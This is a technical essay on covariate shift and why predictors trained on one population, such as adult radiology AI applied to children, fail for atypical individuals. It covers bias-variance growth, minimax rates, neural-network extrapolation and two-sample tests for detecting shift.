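# Covariate shift and the failure of transferred predictors for atypical individuals

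## Covariate shift, and what it means for a single person

Covariate shift occurs when the inputs to a predictor are distributed differently in the training data and the data to which it is later applied, while the relation between inputs and outcome stays the same. Standard methods for fitting a predictor assume that the two distributions match, which is rarely exactly true in practice. Most of the theory compares two populations, but many decisions based on predictors concern one person, who may resemble hardly anyone in the training data. The theory does not carry over unchanged to that person.

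Developers build most image-reading software in radiology for adults. Of 196 radiology tools with US approval in 2022, only six were cleared specifically for children. *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging* (Laborie, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies in which researchers ran adult software on children without retraining it, and performance fell in 18 of them. One of the 20, by Hardie and colleagues (2023), tested a detector of lung nodules, which are small round growths, on CT scans of children with known or suspected cancer. The detector found 95.5% of the nodules in adults but only 53.1% in the children, probably because the children's nodules were smaller, averaging 5.4 mm across compared with 11.0 mm in the adults.

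Age matters within childhood too. *Diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence approved for adults* tested adult chest X-ray software on 2,273 images from patients aged 18 or younger. The software's accuracy was 87.5%, rising to 96.9% when children aged two or under and all findings of an enlarged heart were excluded. The overall figure is therefore a poor guide to the software's accuracy for either a toddler or a sixteen-year-old. The thymus, a gland that shrinks with age, may cause some of the errors in the youngest children. It casts a shadow near the heart in small children, and *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis* raises the possibility that adult software mistakes this shadow for an enlarged heart.

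A 5 mm nodule probably looks much the same in a child and an adult, and the adult scans presumably contained fewer nodules of that size. The thymus is a different problem, because a shadow that suggests disease in an adult can be a healthy thymus in a toddler.

### The kinds of shift

The source is the population on which developers trained the predictor, and the target is the population or person to which someone applies it. Write X for the inputs, Y for the outcome and f for the predictor. A loss function ℓ puts a price on each mistake: with squared error, a prediction of 7 against an outcome of 10 costs 9. The expected loss, or "true risk" in the vocabulary of Lemberger and Panico (2020), in *A Primer on Domain Adaptation*, is the average price over a population:

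R_source(f) = E_source[ℓ(Y, f(X))]

R_target(f) = E_target[ℓ(Y, f(X))]

Training drives down an estimate of R_source. The people who rely on the predictor live with R_target.

Under **covariate shift** the inputs have different distributions and the outcome given the inputs does not:

p_source(x) ≠ p_target(x), p_source(y | x) = p_target(y | x)

Amos Storkey, in the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, describes a model that predicts five-year lung cancer risk from smoking habits. A public smoking ban then leads fewer people to smoke heavily, but the risk associated with any given smoking habit stays the same.

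**Label shift**, which Storkey calls prior probability shift, runs the other way. The outcomes change in frequency, while the inputs that go with each outcome stay the same:

p_source(y) ≠ p_target(y), p_source(x | y) = p_target(x | y)

Spam filtering is a standard example of label shift, since one inbox may receive more spam than another even though spam looks the same in both. Label shift is most plausible when the outcome produces the inputs, as a disease produces its symptoms, whereas covariate shift suits inputs that come before the outcome. Label shift also changes p(y | x). Suppose half of the training mail was spam and the filter gives a message a 90% chance of being spam. In an inbox where only a tenth of the mail is spam, the same message has a 50% chance of being spam, by Bayes' rule.

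**Conditional shift** is any change in the relation itself:

p_source(y | x) ≠ p_target(y | x)

The thymus shadow is an example, if the predictor does not take age into account. Many authors call this concept shift, but they disagree about its scope. Lemberger and Panico reserve the term for cases where the distribution of the inputs stays the same. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, also use it when that distribution changes. The looser definition is more useful here, since moving to a new population often changes both the distribution of the inputs and their relationship to the outcome. A kidney-injury model developed on US veterans, 94% of them male, seems to be such a case. It did worse for women, and a gap remained after researchers matched female patients across two health systems, according to the University of Michigan's *An AI model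 predicting acute kidney injury works*.

Whether a mismatch counts as covariate or conditional shift depends partly on what the developers chose to measure. A predictor of heart disease that used only the width of the heart's shadow would face conditional shift between adults and toddlers, because the same width indicates a different probability of disease in each group. If age were added as an input, the relation between the inputs and disease might well be the same for everybody. The problem would then be covariate shift, but the adult training data would still contain no toddlers from whom to learn that part of the relation.

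### The density ratio and overlap

Under covariate shift, a predictor's expected loss at any particular x is the same in the source and the target. The two averages differ only because they give each x a different amount of weight, and the density ratio measures that difference:

w(x) = p_target(x) / p_source(x)

An input with w(x) = 5 is five times as likely under the target as under the source. Counting each source case w(x) times turns one expected loss into the other:

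R_target(f) = E_source[w(X) · ℓ(Y, f(X))]

This identity is the basis of the reweighting methods, which must first estimate w from data.

It also needs overlap, meaning that every input that can occur in the target can also occur in the source (p_source(x) > 0 wherever p_target(x) > 0). Without overlap, the ratio has a zero in its denominator, and the covariate shift assumption alone guarantees almost nothing. In the *Dataset Shift* collection, Shai Ben-David constructs two tasks that share the same p(y | x), yet a predictor that is perfect on the source is wrong on every case in the target. This can happen only if the source and target share essentially no inputs, because the predictor would have to be both always right and always wrong on any input they shared.

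Overlap can hold formally and still be of little help. Suppose the source inputs follow N(0,1), the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the target inputs follow N(2,1). Every real number can occur under both. The ratio is w(x) = exp(2x − 2), which is about 0.14 at x = 0, about 7.4 at x = 2 and nearly 3,000 at x = 5. Theorists therefore often make a stronger assumption. Kato, Matsui and Inokuchi (2024), in *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation*, assume that the ratio stays below a fixed constant, which is not true for this pair of bell curves.

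### When covariate shift changes the best fit

Hidetoshi Shimodaira gave covariate shift its modern formulation in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). Shimodaira also coined the term, according to *Conditional Akaike information under covariate shift with application to small area estimation*. The 2000 paper's central result is that the harm from covariate shift depends on the model family, the set of functions the fitting procedure chooses from.

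Suppose first that the family contains the true conditional distribution, so that some parameter θ* gives exactly the real p(y | x). A parameter's log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the observed outcome. At any single x, no other parameter has a lower expected log loss than θ*, because the difference is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, which is never negative. Tian (2024) uses this in *Lecture 3* to show that θ* is also at least as good as any other parameter on average, whatever the distribution of inputs. Source and target therefore have the same best fit, and the ordinary fit will find it with enough source data.

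When the model family does not contain the true function, the model is misspecified and no single parameter value is best for all inputs. Improving the fit in one region worsens it in another, and fitting to the source data gives more weight to regions where source inputs are dense. Kanamori and Shimodaira give a worked example in the book edited by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues. The true relation is y = −x + x³ plus noise, and the analyst fits a straight line. Source inputs have mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, and target inputs have mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3.

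With unlimited data, the best straight line is y = −0.25 + 0.5x for this source and y = −0.73x for the target, so the slopes have opposite signs. For someone at x = −0.3, the true average outcome is 0.27. The target's line gives 0.22 and the source's line gives −0.40. The relation between x and y is the same in both populations, and the source's line is the best straight line for the people it came from.

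Storkey reads these results differently. A stranger's smoking habits should not alter the prediction for someone whose own habits are unchanged, so a model that properly describes p(y | x) needs no correction for covariate shift. On this view, adapting to the target lets an analyst use a simple model that fits one region instead of a rich model that fits everywhere.

That seems right in principle, but Kanamori and Shimodaira observe that in practice a fitted model nearly always departs somewhat from the truth, and a richer family of models helps only where there are data to choose among them. Many curves fit the source data about equally well but diverge outside their range. Shimodaira's reassuring result about correct models is also a large-sample result, so it doesn't establish how far a model fitted to a few hundred people can be from the truth at a point where none of them lies.

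### One person as the target

A population has a distribution of inputs, and anyone with enough records can estimate it. A person who comes to a clinic once supplies a single input, x*. The target is then a point, and the expected loss becomes

R(x*) = E[ℓ(Y, f(x*)) | X = x*]

R(x*) is not averaged over inputs, so accurate predictions for other people cannot make up for a bad one for this person. A predictor can have an excellent R_target over a whole hospital and still have a very poor R(x*) for one of its patients.

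A target concentrated on one point has no ordinary density, so the density ratio w would have to be infinite at x* and zero everywhere else. With continuous measurements, there will usually be no source example at exactly x*, and so nothing to reweight. Kanamori and Shimodaira get around this by letting the analyst specify an "imaginary" target density that marks the region where accuracy matters. The analyst could centre a narrow one on x*, but would have to choose its width, and no measurement of this person can determine what that width should be.

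An unusual input is also weak evidence of a shift. About one draw in 370 from N(0,1) lies more than three standard deviations from the mean, so a large source population routinely includes such people. From here on, an atypical individual is a person from either population whose inputs lie where the source has few or no examples. If p(y | x) is the same in both populations, the prediction for a given x doesn't depend on which population the person belongs to.

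Another person may have ordinary inputs but an unusual relation between inputs and outcome. This person is conditionally atypical, and the analyst cannot detect this from x* alone. Whether the analyst can detect it at all depends on what else they know, and there are three situations to distinguish.

- **Only the person's inputs are known.** A child has one scan, and nobody yet knows the diagnosis. The analyst can work out how far x* lies from the source data and can check nothing about this child's own relation between inputs and outcome.
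- **Many unlabelled inputs from the person are known.** A spam filter trained on public mail arrives in an inbox holding thousands of messages that nobody has sorted. The person has become a small population, and the analyst can estimate its input distribution and compare it with the source. Which messages this person regards as spam remains unknown.
- **Some labelled outcomes are known.** The owner of the inbox has marked 50 messages as spam or not. The analyst can now compare predictions with results for this very person, and only here does conditional atypicality show up directly.

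Tamang and colleagues similarly sort methods for whole populations by the target data they use. Transfer learning uses labelled target data, domain adaptation uses unlabelled target data, and domain generalization uses none. A single person with one known input falls between the last two, because one point is some target data but far too little to estimate a distribution.

A person's own outcomes can be used to correct a forecast only if they can be observed repeatedly. A smoker either develops lung cancer within five years or does not, and that single result comes too late to correct the forecast. Blood pressure or the response to a repeated treatment can be measured dozens of times in the same person, so earlier results can be used to correct later forecasts.

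### A running example

One artificial example will serve throughout. Source inputs follow N(0,1), and the true relation is

y = x + 0.1x² + ε

where the noise ε has mean 0 and variance 1. The analyst does not know this formula and fits a straight line, y = a + bx, by least squares. The model is therefore misspecified, though only mildly where most of the source data lie: at x = 1 the curved term adds 0.1 to the outcome, a tenth of the noise's standard deviation. An atypical individual is someone far from zero, at x = 4 for instance, whose outcomes still follow the formula. A conditionally atypical person can sit at x = 0, in the thick of the data, and follow a different one.

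## Why prediction error grows away from the training data

Under squared error, the expected loss at a single input has three parts. Write f*(x) for the true average outcome at x, f̂(x) for the prediction of a model fitted to one random source sample, and σ² for the variance of the noise. Averaging over source samples and over the noise in the person's own outcome gives

E[(Y − f̂(x))²] = σ² + Var(f̂(x)) + (E[f̂(x)] − f*(x))²

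The noise σ² is the spread of outcomes among people with identical inputs, and no predictor built on those inputs can remove it. The variance measures how much the prediction at x would change if the developers had collected a different source sample. The last term is the squared bias, where the bias is the gap between the truth and the average prediction across possible source samples. Real noise may vary with x, but in the running example it is 1 everywhere, so any growth in error must come from variance or bias.

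### A straight line, followed outward

Least squares makes each prediction a weighted sum of the source outcomes y. Let M be the table of source inputs, one row per case with a leading column of ones, and let x carry a leading 1 as well. Then f̂(x) = xᵀ(MᵀM)⁻¹Mᵀy. Because the noise in each outcome is independent and has variance σ²,

Var(f̂(x)) = σ² · xᵀ(MᵀM)⁻¹x

The factor multiplying σ² is the **leverage** of x. With one input it simplifies to

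1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

where x̄ is the source mean. The 1/n reflects uncertainty about the height of the line. The rest reflects uncertainty about its slope, which matters more the further x lies from the mean. (With several inputs, leverage rises with the squared Mahalanobis distance from the source mean, a common deviation score.) For 100 source cases drawn from N(0,1), the leverage is about (1 + x²)/100, which is 0.01 at x = 0 and 0.17 at x = 4.

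The bias arises because a straight line cannot fit the 0.1x² term. The best straight line for this source is y = x + 0.1, since that term averages 0.1 and, by symmetry, does not change the slope. The squared bias at x is therefore 0.01(x² − 1)².

| x | Noise | Variance, 100 cases | Squared bias | Total, 100 cases | Total, 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.02 | 1.01 |
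| 1 | 1 | 0.02 | 0 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 1.14 | 1.09 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 1.74 | 1.64 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.17 | 2.25 | 3.42 | 3.25 |

Far from the mean, variance grows roughly with x² and squared bias with x⁴, so bias becomes the larger part of the error. Collecting a hundred times as much source data nearly eliminates the variance, but the error at x = 4 falls only from 3.42 to 3.25. These large errors barely affect the source population's average error, because fewer than one source case in 10,000 lies above x = 3.8.

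Adding an x² term to the model removes the bias but increases the variance. The variance of the fitted quadratic is about (1 + x² + (x² − 1)²/2)/n, which is 1.3 at x = 4 and n = 100. This is still lower than the line's error of 2.42 (its variance plus its squared bias). By the same approximation, the two models have equal error at around 50 source cases, and with fewer than that the line predicts better for this person despite its bias.

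All of this assumes that the person follows the source's relation between inputs and outcome. A conditionally atypical person at x = 0 might have an average outcome of 2 instead of 0. The line predicts about 0.1, which adds a squared error of 3.6, more than the bias adds at x = 4. Leverage is lowest at x = 0, so it does not indicate this error.

### Flexible models and the local sample

One alternative to the straight line is a method that can fit any curve. Such methods mostly work locally. The simplest is probably k-nearest-neighbour regression, which averages the outcomes of the k source cases closest to x.

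A ball of radius r around x, in d dimensions, contains roughly n · p_source(x) · r^d source cases, so averaging them gives a variance of about σ²/(n · p_source(x) · r^d). The bias depends on how fast f* can change. A standard assumption, Hölder smoothness, is that |f*(x) − f*(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖^β for some constant L, which keeps the squared bias below L²r^(2β). A small ball has few cases and high variance, while a large one averages in people who are too different. The best compromise gives

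error at x ≈ (n · p_source(x))^(−2β/(2β+d))

*A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift* (Zamolodtchikov, 2026) starts from this expression. The source sample size n appears only multiplied by the source density at x, so the relevant quantity for a person at x is n · p_source(x), a kind of local sample size.

In the running example, the number of nearby source cases falls quickly as x moves away from 0. Of 100 source cases, about 38 lie within 0.5 of x = 0, but the expected number within 0.5 of x = 4 is 0.02. An analyst would need about 44,000 source cases to expect ten there.

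Zamolodtchikov and Hang (2024), in *Transfer Learning under Covariate Shift*, vary the number of neighbours, k, from person to person, using fewer where the source density is low. This limits the bias but makes the prediction noisier, and it doesn't help when even the nearest neighbour is far away. For example, the largest of 100 draws from N(0,1) is typically around 2.5, where the average outcome is 3.1, while the average at x = 4 is 5.6. Using the nearest neighbour's outcome as the prediction at x = 4 would give a squared bias of about 6, nearly three times that of the misspecified line.

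*Phase Transition in Nonparametric Minimax Rates for Covariate Shifts on Approximate Manifolds* (Wang, Deb and Mukherjee, 2025) describes how the usefulness of a source case depends on whether the form of f* is known. If f* has a known form with a few unknown parameters, every source case helps to estimate those parameters, wherever it lies, but if the form is unknown, only source cases close to x help to predict at x. The straight-line fit can use all 100 cases to predict at x = 4 only because the analyst has assumed that f* is linear.

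One motivating example in that paper is close to the single-person problem. The source is a large, varied repository of images, and the target is one person's handwritten digits, which make up a small part of it. Suppose the source inputs vary in D dimensions and the target inputs in only d. Wang and colleagues show that, ignoring constants, n source cases are about as useful as n^((2β+d)/(2β+D)) cases from the target itself. With β = 1, D = 10 and d = 1, the exponent is 1/4, so a million source images are about as useful as 32 of the person's own.

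### What any method could achieve

Minimax theory finds the smallest error that any method, not only averaging neighbours, can guarantee for every function f* in a class. Without a shift, this guaranteed error falls as n^(−2β/(2β+d)) for β-smooth functions. With β = 1 and one input, the rate is n^(−2/3), so halving the error takes about 2.8 times as much data.

With a shift, the rate depends on how the two input distributions overlap, which Kpotufe and Martinet proposed measuring with the **transfer exponent** in 2021. Roughly, it is the smallest γ for which the source mass in a ball of radius r around any target input is at least a constant times r^γ times the target mass. A larger γ means source cases thin out faster as the ball shrinks. If a ball contains on the order of n · r^(d+γ) source cases, the earlier compromise gives a rate of n^(−2β/(2β+d+γ)).

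This works for inputs in a bounded range. If the inputs are unbounded and the target has a heavier tail than the source, the transfer exponent is infinite and the theory implies that source data are useless. Zamolodtchikov and Hang object that this can't be right in general, because the relation learned on the source still holds in the target. Zamolodtchikov replaces the exponent with a **transfer function**:

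T(γ) = E_target[p_source(X)^(−γ)]

It averages, over people in the target, a penalty that grows as the source density at their inputs approaches zero. A larger γ makes the penalty harsher, and beyond some threshold γ* the average can become infinite. Using source data alone, and up to logarithmic factors, the achievable error falls as

n^(−min(γ*, 2β/(2β+d)))

For example, suppose source inputs are exponential with mean 1 and target inputs are exponential with mean μ. Then γ* = 1/μ. With β = 1 and one input, the error still shrinks at the rate n^(−2/3) for target means up to 1.5, so a moderate shift increases the error by at most a constant factor. At μ = 10 the rate drops to n^(−0.1), and halving the error takes about a thousand times as much source data. Zamolodtchikov proves a matching lower bound using heavy-tailed Pareto distributions, which shows that the slow rates are not specific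 to one estimator. The theorems don't strictly cover the running example, because it uses bell curves, whose tails fall too steeply for the assumptions.

Smoothness affects this rate only through 2β/(2β+d). Once γ* is smaller than that fraction, a smoother f* does not improve the rate. Zamolodtchikov and Hang note that when the source and target distributions do not overlap at all, the worst-case error stays above a fixed constant however large n becomes. Viel (2026), in *Nearest-neighbour matching on unbounded supports and covariate shift transfer*, discards a prediction when the nearest source cases are too far away, on the grounds that distant observations carry no relevant information about the value of a general smooth function.

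Viel's results concern an easier task, estimating an average over the whole target population. Matching each target person to a single source neighbour can be enough for this, because the noise averages out over thousands of matches. But a prediction for one person copied from one neighbour contains all of that neighbour's noise, however large the source dataset is.

These lower bounds apply to functions with limited smoothness, and real relations may be much smoother. *Into the danger zone* (2026) examines which assumptions about the true function permit stable extrapolation, and how far. It considers holomorphic functions, which have a convergent power series around every point, and cites a growing body of work in scientific computing where networks extrapolated well beyond what pessimistic guarantees imply. In principle, exact values on any small interval determine such a function everywhere.

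Noisy training data may not determine how a function behaves outside their range. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) compares sin(x) with its degree-9 Taylor polynomial on the interval from −π to π. Both functions are smooth, and they differ by less than 0.01 on that interval, so with enough noise or too few samples no test on the training data can tell them apart. At x = 2π, however, the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 12. An analyst who knows that the outcome is periodic can choose the sine, but that knowledge has to come from outside the data.

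### Neural networks outside their training data

Researchers have reported that neural networks far from their training data can either continue a trend indefinitely or stop responding to the input and predict something close to the average.

Networks built from ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise, typically continue trends. Such a network is made of straight pieces, so it must be straight beyond its last bend. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, showed that this happens almost immediately outside the training range. They fitted straight lines to the networks' predictions there, along directions away from the origin, and the lines always explained more than 99% of the variation. They also proved that, for very wide two-layer networks trained by gradient descent, the slope approaches a constant, with an error of order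 1/t at distance t from the origin.

In experiments by Xu and colleagues, networks failed to extrapolate quadratics, cosines and square roots. They extrapolated linear functions as long as the training inputs covered every direction. Errors on linear functions were much larger when the researchers held one input constant during training or restricted some inputs to one sign. A hospital that always used the same scanner setting would supply data with one input held constant.

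Smoother units don't necessarily reduce this error. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained small networks on y = x² between −3 and 3. A network of GELU units, a smooth variant of ReLU common in language models, predicted about 1,100 at x = 200, where the correct value is 40,000. A network of sigmoid units, whose outputs are bounded, levelled off at about 20 on one side of the training range and 23 on the other.

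Continuing a trend sometimes works well. Suppose a ReLU network learned the running example's curve perfectly up to x = 2.5 and then continued in a straight line. At x = 4, it would predict 5.4 against a true average of 5.6, far better than the least-squares line. At x = 10, it would predict 14.4 against a true average of 20.

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reports that networks' predictions tend to move towards a constant as inputs become less like the training data. This constant is the single prediction that minimises the training loss when the network must ignore the input. Under squared error it is the average training outcome, and for a classifier it is the frequency of each class. Kang and colleagues tested eight image and text datasets with three loss functions. The shifts included skin lesions from patients in other countries,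 blurred faces and product reviews by new users. The researchers measured the size of each shift by training a simple classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs. This classifier scores 0.5 if the two are indistinguishable and 1 if it always succeeds. As the score rose, predictions moved closer to the constant, fairly consistently across datasets and types of network.

Their explanation is that a trained network's weights respond mainly to the few directions in which training inputs vary. An unfamiliar input lines up poorly with those directions, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer. The output then approaches the sum of the network's fixed bias terms, which they found was close to the best constant guess. They measured this shrinkage in image classifiers and proved a version of it for a simplified type of ReLU network.

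The trend holds between populations but may not hold between individuals within one, because each data point in the main comparison is a whole dataset. For the product reviews, the researchers kept only the shifted examples that the model had misclassified, which probably favours the hypothesis, since wrong answers tend to be less confident. There were also clear exceptions. Inputs deliberately altered to fool a digit classifier moved its predictions away from the constant. Speckled noise on photographs of faces made a model predict higher ages, possibly because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

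Rocha and colleagues argue that each finding is correct in its own setting. Runaway trends occur in regression networks with few inputs, unbounded outputs and no normalisation layers, which rescale the values inside a network. Reversion occurs with high-dimensional inputs, and a classifier's probabilities can't grow without limit because they must sum to one. The number of inputs seems to matter more than normalisation, since Kang and colleagues saw the same shrinking signal in networks without normalisation layers.

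Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved that for infinitely wide ReLU networks without layer normalisation, there are always training sets that make the average prediction grow without limit. Adding one layer of normalisation anywhere in the network keeps the average prediction bounded. They suggest that unbounded growth is rare in high dimensions because most pairs of training inputs are then nearly perpendicular, which makes the training sets that cause it very unlikely.

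Ziomek and colleagues then trained networks on proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms and tested them on larger ones. Networks with layer normalisation explained 50% of the variation in the outcome, a measure of structural similarity, and a standard network explained 31%. On small proteins, all of these networks explained close to 60%. XGBoost, a method based on decision trees whose predictions also level off outside the training range, explained only 27% on the larger proteins, so bounded output alone probably doesn't account for the advantage of layer normalisation. In another test, networks estimated age from photographs of people whose ethnic category was missing from the training data. The best version explained 47% of the variation for these people and 68% for the groups in the training data. Ziomek and colleagues state that a stable prediction can still be wrong.

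The constant answer that a language model falls back on for unfamiliar questions can depend on a small part of its training data. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, on multiple-choice questions. They arranged the training data so that the correct answers to questions beyond the model's knowledge were B half the time and C the other half. On new questions beyond its knowledge, the model's answers approached the same even split. When they labelled the unfamiliar examples "I don't know", the model defaulted to that answer instead, so developers can to some extent choose the fallback.

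A predictor that reverts to a constant away from the training data is therefore only as accurate there as that constant. In the running example, the best constant guess is 0.1, and at x = 4 its squared error is about 30, compared with 2.25 for the straight line. Errors from reversion are also harder to spot because, as Rocha and colleagues observe, a plausible middling value arouses less suspicion than an absurdly large one. A patient unlike anyone in the training data may receive the prediction for an average patient, with no warning that it is a guess.

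### Shifts that do little or no harm

Some shifts reduce error because the target has proportionally fewer of the people who are hardest to predict. If the running example's target inputs follow N(0, 0.25), a narrower bell curve in the middle of the source, the average variance of the fitted line falls from 0.02 to 0.0125 and the average squared bias from 0.02 to 0.007.

With many inputs, prediction error depends on the direction from the training data as well as the distance. Let λᵢ be the variance of the source inputs along their i-th principal direction and rᵢ the variance of the target inputs along the same direction. If both populations have mean zero and the model has no intercept, the average leverage over the target is about (1/n) Σ rᵢ/λᵢ. This sum rises when target variance shifts from directions in which the source varied a lot to directions in which it hardly varied, and falls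 when the shift is reversed.

Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021), in *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, extend this kind of analysis to a simplified neural network with a random first layer, where training adjusts only the output weights. They rank shifts by severity independently of the model. For shifts that leave the overall scale of the inputs unchanged, this ranking is enough to determine whether error rises or falls.

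Tripuraneni and colleagues also prove that once a model has more parameters than it needs to fit the data, adding more never increases its error on the shifted population. This contradicts the intuition that large models are fragile, but the result applies to a narrow setting. The inputs are Gaussian, the true relation is linear, and in the limit they study, the model can learn only linear functions. The theorem therefore doesn't cover errors that come from missing a curve, such as the error of 2.25, and it concerns only the average error over the target population.

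The online tutorial *Covariate shift*, from Gaël Varoquaux's website, uses hospital data to show that a more flexible model can help when the relationship being modeled is curved. It predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from public intensive-care records. Most patients in the source sample had spent a while on a ward before intensive care, while most in the target sample were admitted straight away. The tutorial measures ranking by AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient with sepsis than to a random patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

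| Model | AUC, source | AUC, target | Predicted sepsis rate, target | Observed sepsis rate, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.592 | 0.496 | 3.0% | 5.0% |
| Non-linear | 0.601 | 0.576 | 4.3% | 5.0% |

Sepsis was more common after long delays, but its rate also spiked among patients who went straight to intensive care, probably because they were already the sickest. The non-linear model had learned this spike, but a linear model can represent only the overall trend. The linear model therefore predicted the lowest risk for the patients whose risk was highest, and did marginally worse than chance.

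The tutorial says the non-linear model did not degrade at all, which is a slight overstatement because its score fell by 0.025. But a difference of that size is within sampling error, since the held-out source sample contains only about 180 sepsis cases. Neither model performed well even before the shift. The non-linear model also still had examples of the spike to learn from, because the tutorial made immediate admissions rarer in the source data without excluding them. A model predicting for a person at x = 4 has no such examples.

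## Testing whether a target population differs from the source

Users of a predictor usually see inputs from the target population long before they learn the outcomes. A hospital that adopts a model of five-year cancer risk will have hundreds of patients' records within weeks but wait years for the diagnoses. In the meantime, an analyst can at least compare the new inputs with those from the source population.

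Statisticians use a two-sample test to check whether the target population differs from the source. The null hypothesis is that p_source(x) = p_target(x). The analyst computes a number from the two samples that tends to be larger when the distributions differ. The p-value is the probability of getting a number at least that large if the null hypothesis were true. If the p-value falls below a threshold, often 5%, the analyst concludes that there has been a shift. The threshold is also the false alarm rate. The test's power is the probability that it detects a real shift.

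### One input at a time

For a single continuous input, the usual choice is the **Kolmogorov–Smirnov test**. Let F(z) be the share of a sample with values at or below z. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two samples' curves:

Z = max over z of |F_source(z) − F_target(z)|

An analyst who tests each of 100 inputs separately for a shift at the 5% level should expect about five false alarms even if nothing has shifted. To limit these, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests.

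Tests that compare one input at a time cannot detect a change that affects only the relationship between inputs, however many patients there are. Suppose doctors at the source hospital give lower doses of a drug to patients with poor kidney function, while doctors at the target hospital don't adjust the dose. The distributions of dose and kidney function could each be the same at both hospitals, so there would be no difference for single-input tests to detect. But patients with poor kidney function and a high dose would be common in the target and rare in the source. These patients are atypical, although neither measurement is unusual on its own.

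### Maximum mean discrepancy

**Maximum mean discrepancy** (MMD) compares whole cases instead of single inputs. It needs a kernel k(x, x′), a similarity score that is 1 for identical cases and falls towards 0 as they move apart. A common choice is k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/σ), where σ sets how quickly similarity fades. If X and X′ are independent draws from the source and Z and Z′ are independent draws from the target, then

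MMD² = E[k(X, X′)] + E[k(Z, Z′)] − 2E[k(X, Z)]

The squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD²) is the average similarity within the source plus the average within the target, minus twice the average between them. If a characteristic kernel, such as the Gaussian, measures similarity, MMD² is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The analyst estimates each term by averaging over pairs of cases, without pairing any case with itself. The analyst then shuffles the source and target labels many times, and the p-value is the proportion of shuffles that give an MMD² at least as large as the one from the original data.

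For the bell curves N(0,1) and N(2,1), with σ = 2, the average similarity is 0.58 within each population and 0.30 between them, so MMD² is about 0.56. In the kidney example, suppose each input follows N(0,1) in both hospitals, but the inputs are uncorrelated in the source and have a correlation of 0.8 in the target. MMD² is then only about 0.04, but because it isn't zero, a large enough sample will reveal the shift.

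### The classifier test

Another approach is to train a model to tell source cases from target cases, as Kang and colleagues did to measure the size of their shifts. *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (2023) credits Friedman with the idea, and Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, worked out how the test behaves. The procedure is:

1. Take equal numbers of cases from the source and the target, and label them 0 and 1.
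2. Shuffle them and set some aside, for instance half.
3. Train a classifier on the rest to predict the label from the inputs.
4. Measure its accuracy on the cases set aside.

Without a shift, the classifier performs at chance level, and its accuracy on m held-out cases is approximately normal with mean 0.5 and variance 1/(4m).

Suppose the analyst has 500 source cases and 500 target cases, and holds out 500 of the 1,000 for testing. If the populations do not differ, the classifier's expected accuracy is 50% with a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points, and it exceeds 53.7% only 5% of the time. If the classifier labels 280 of the 500 correctly, its accuracy is 56%, which is 2.7 standard deviations above chance (p ≈ 0.004), so the analyst concludes that the populations differ.

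Small shifts need far more data. In the running example, let the target inputs follow N(0.1, 1) instead of N(0,1). The best possible classifier guesses "target" whenever x is above 0.05, and it is right only 52% of the time. Lopez-Paz and Oquab give the approximate power for a true accuracy of 0.5 + ε:

power = Φ((ε√m − z/2) / √(1/4 − ε²))

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of N(0,1), and z is 1.645 for a 5% false alarm rate. With 500 held-out cases, the test would detect this shift 23% of the time. It would need about 3,860 cases to reach 80% power, compared with about 620 if the accuracy were 55% and 150 if it were 60%.

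The test also needs extra data, because the cases used to train the classifier can't be reused to test whether the populations differ. According to *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022), this makes it unsuitable for small datasets, and counting right and wrong answers reduces its statistical power. In *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability*, Cai, Goggin and Jiang (2019) use the classifier's probabilities instead, so that a confident correct answer counts for more than an uncertain one.

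An analyst can see where the populations differ by examining the cases that the classifier most confidently assigns to the target. The analyst can also use the classifier's probabilities to estimate the density ratios for reweighting.

Rabanser and colleagues compared these tests on two sets of images, one of handwritten digits and one of small photographs. They simulated shifts with changes such as adding noise, rotating images and removing most examples of one class. The table gives the share of shifts that each test detected at the 5% level.

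| Test | 10 target images | 100 target images | 1,000 target images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov, raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov, predictor's outputs | 19% | 47% | 70% |
| MMD, raw pixels | 14% | 28% | 55% |
| MMD, images compressed by an untrained network | 20% | 43% | 61% |
| Classifier test | 1% | 21% | 51% |

Testing the outputs of an image classifier one at a time worked best overall, even though separate tests ignore how the outputs vary together. This is probably because each output combines information from every pixel. The method could miss shifts that leave the outputs unchanged, but Rabanser and colleagues think such shifts are unlikely to happen by accident.

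They also varied the share of target images that had changed. With 100 target images, the test on the predictor's outputs detected 64% of shifts that affected every image but only 25% of those that affected one image in ten. They suggest that methods for spotting individual outliers may work better when only a small share of images has changed.

### Detectable shifts that do no harm

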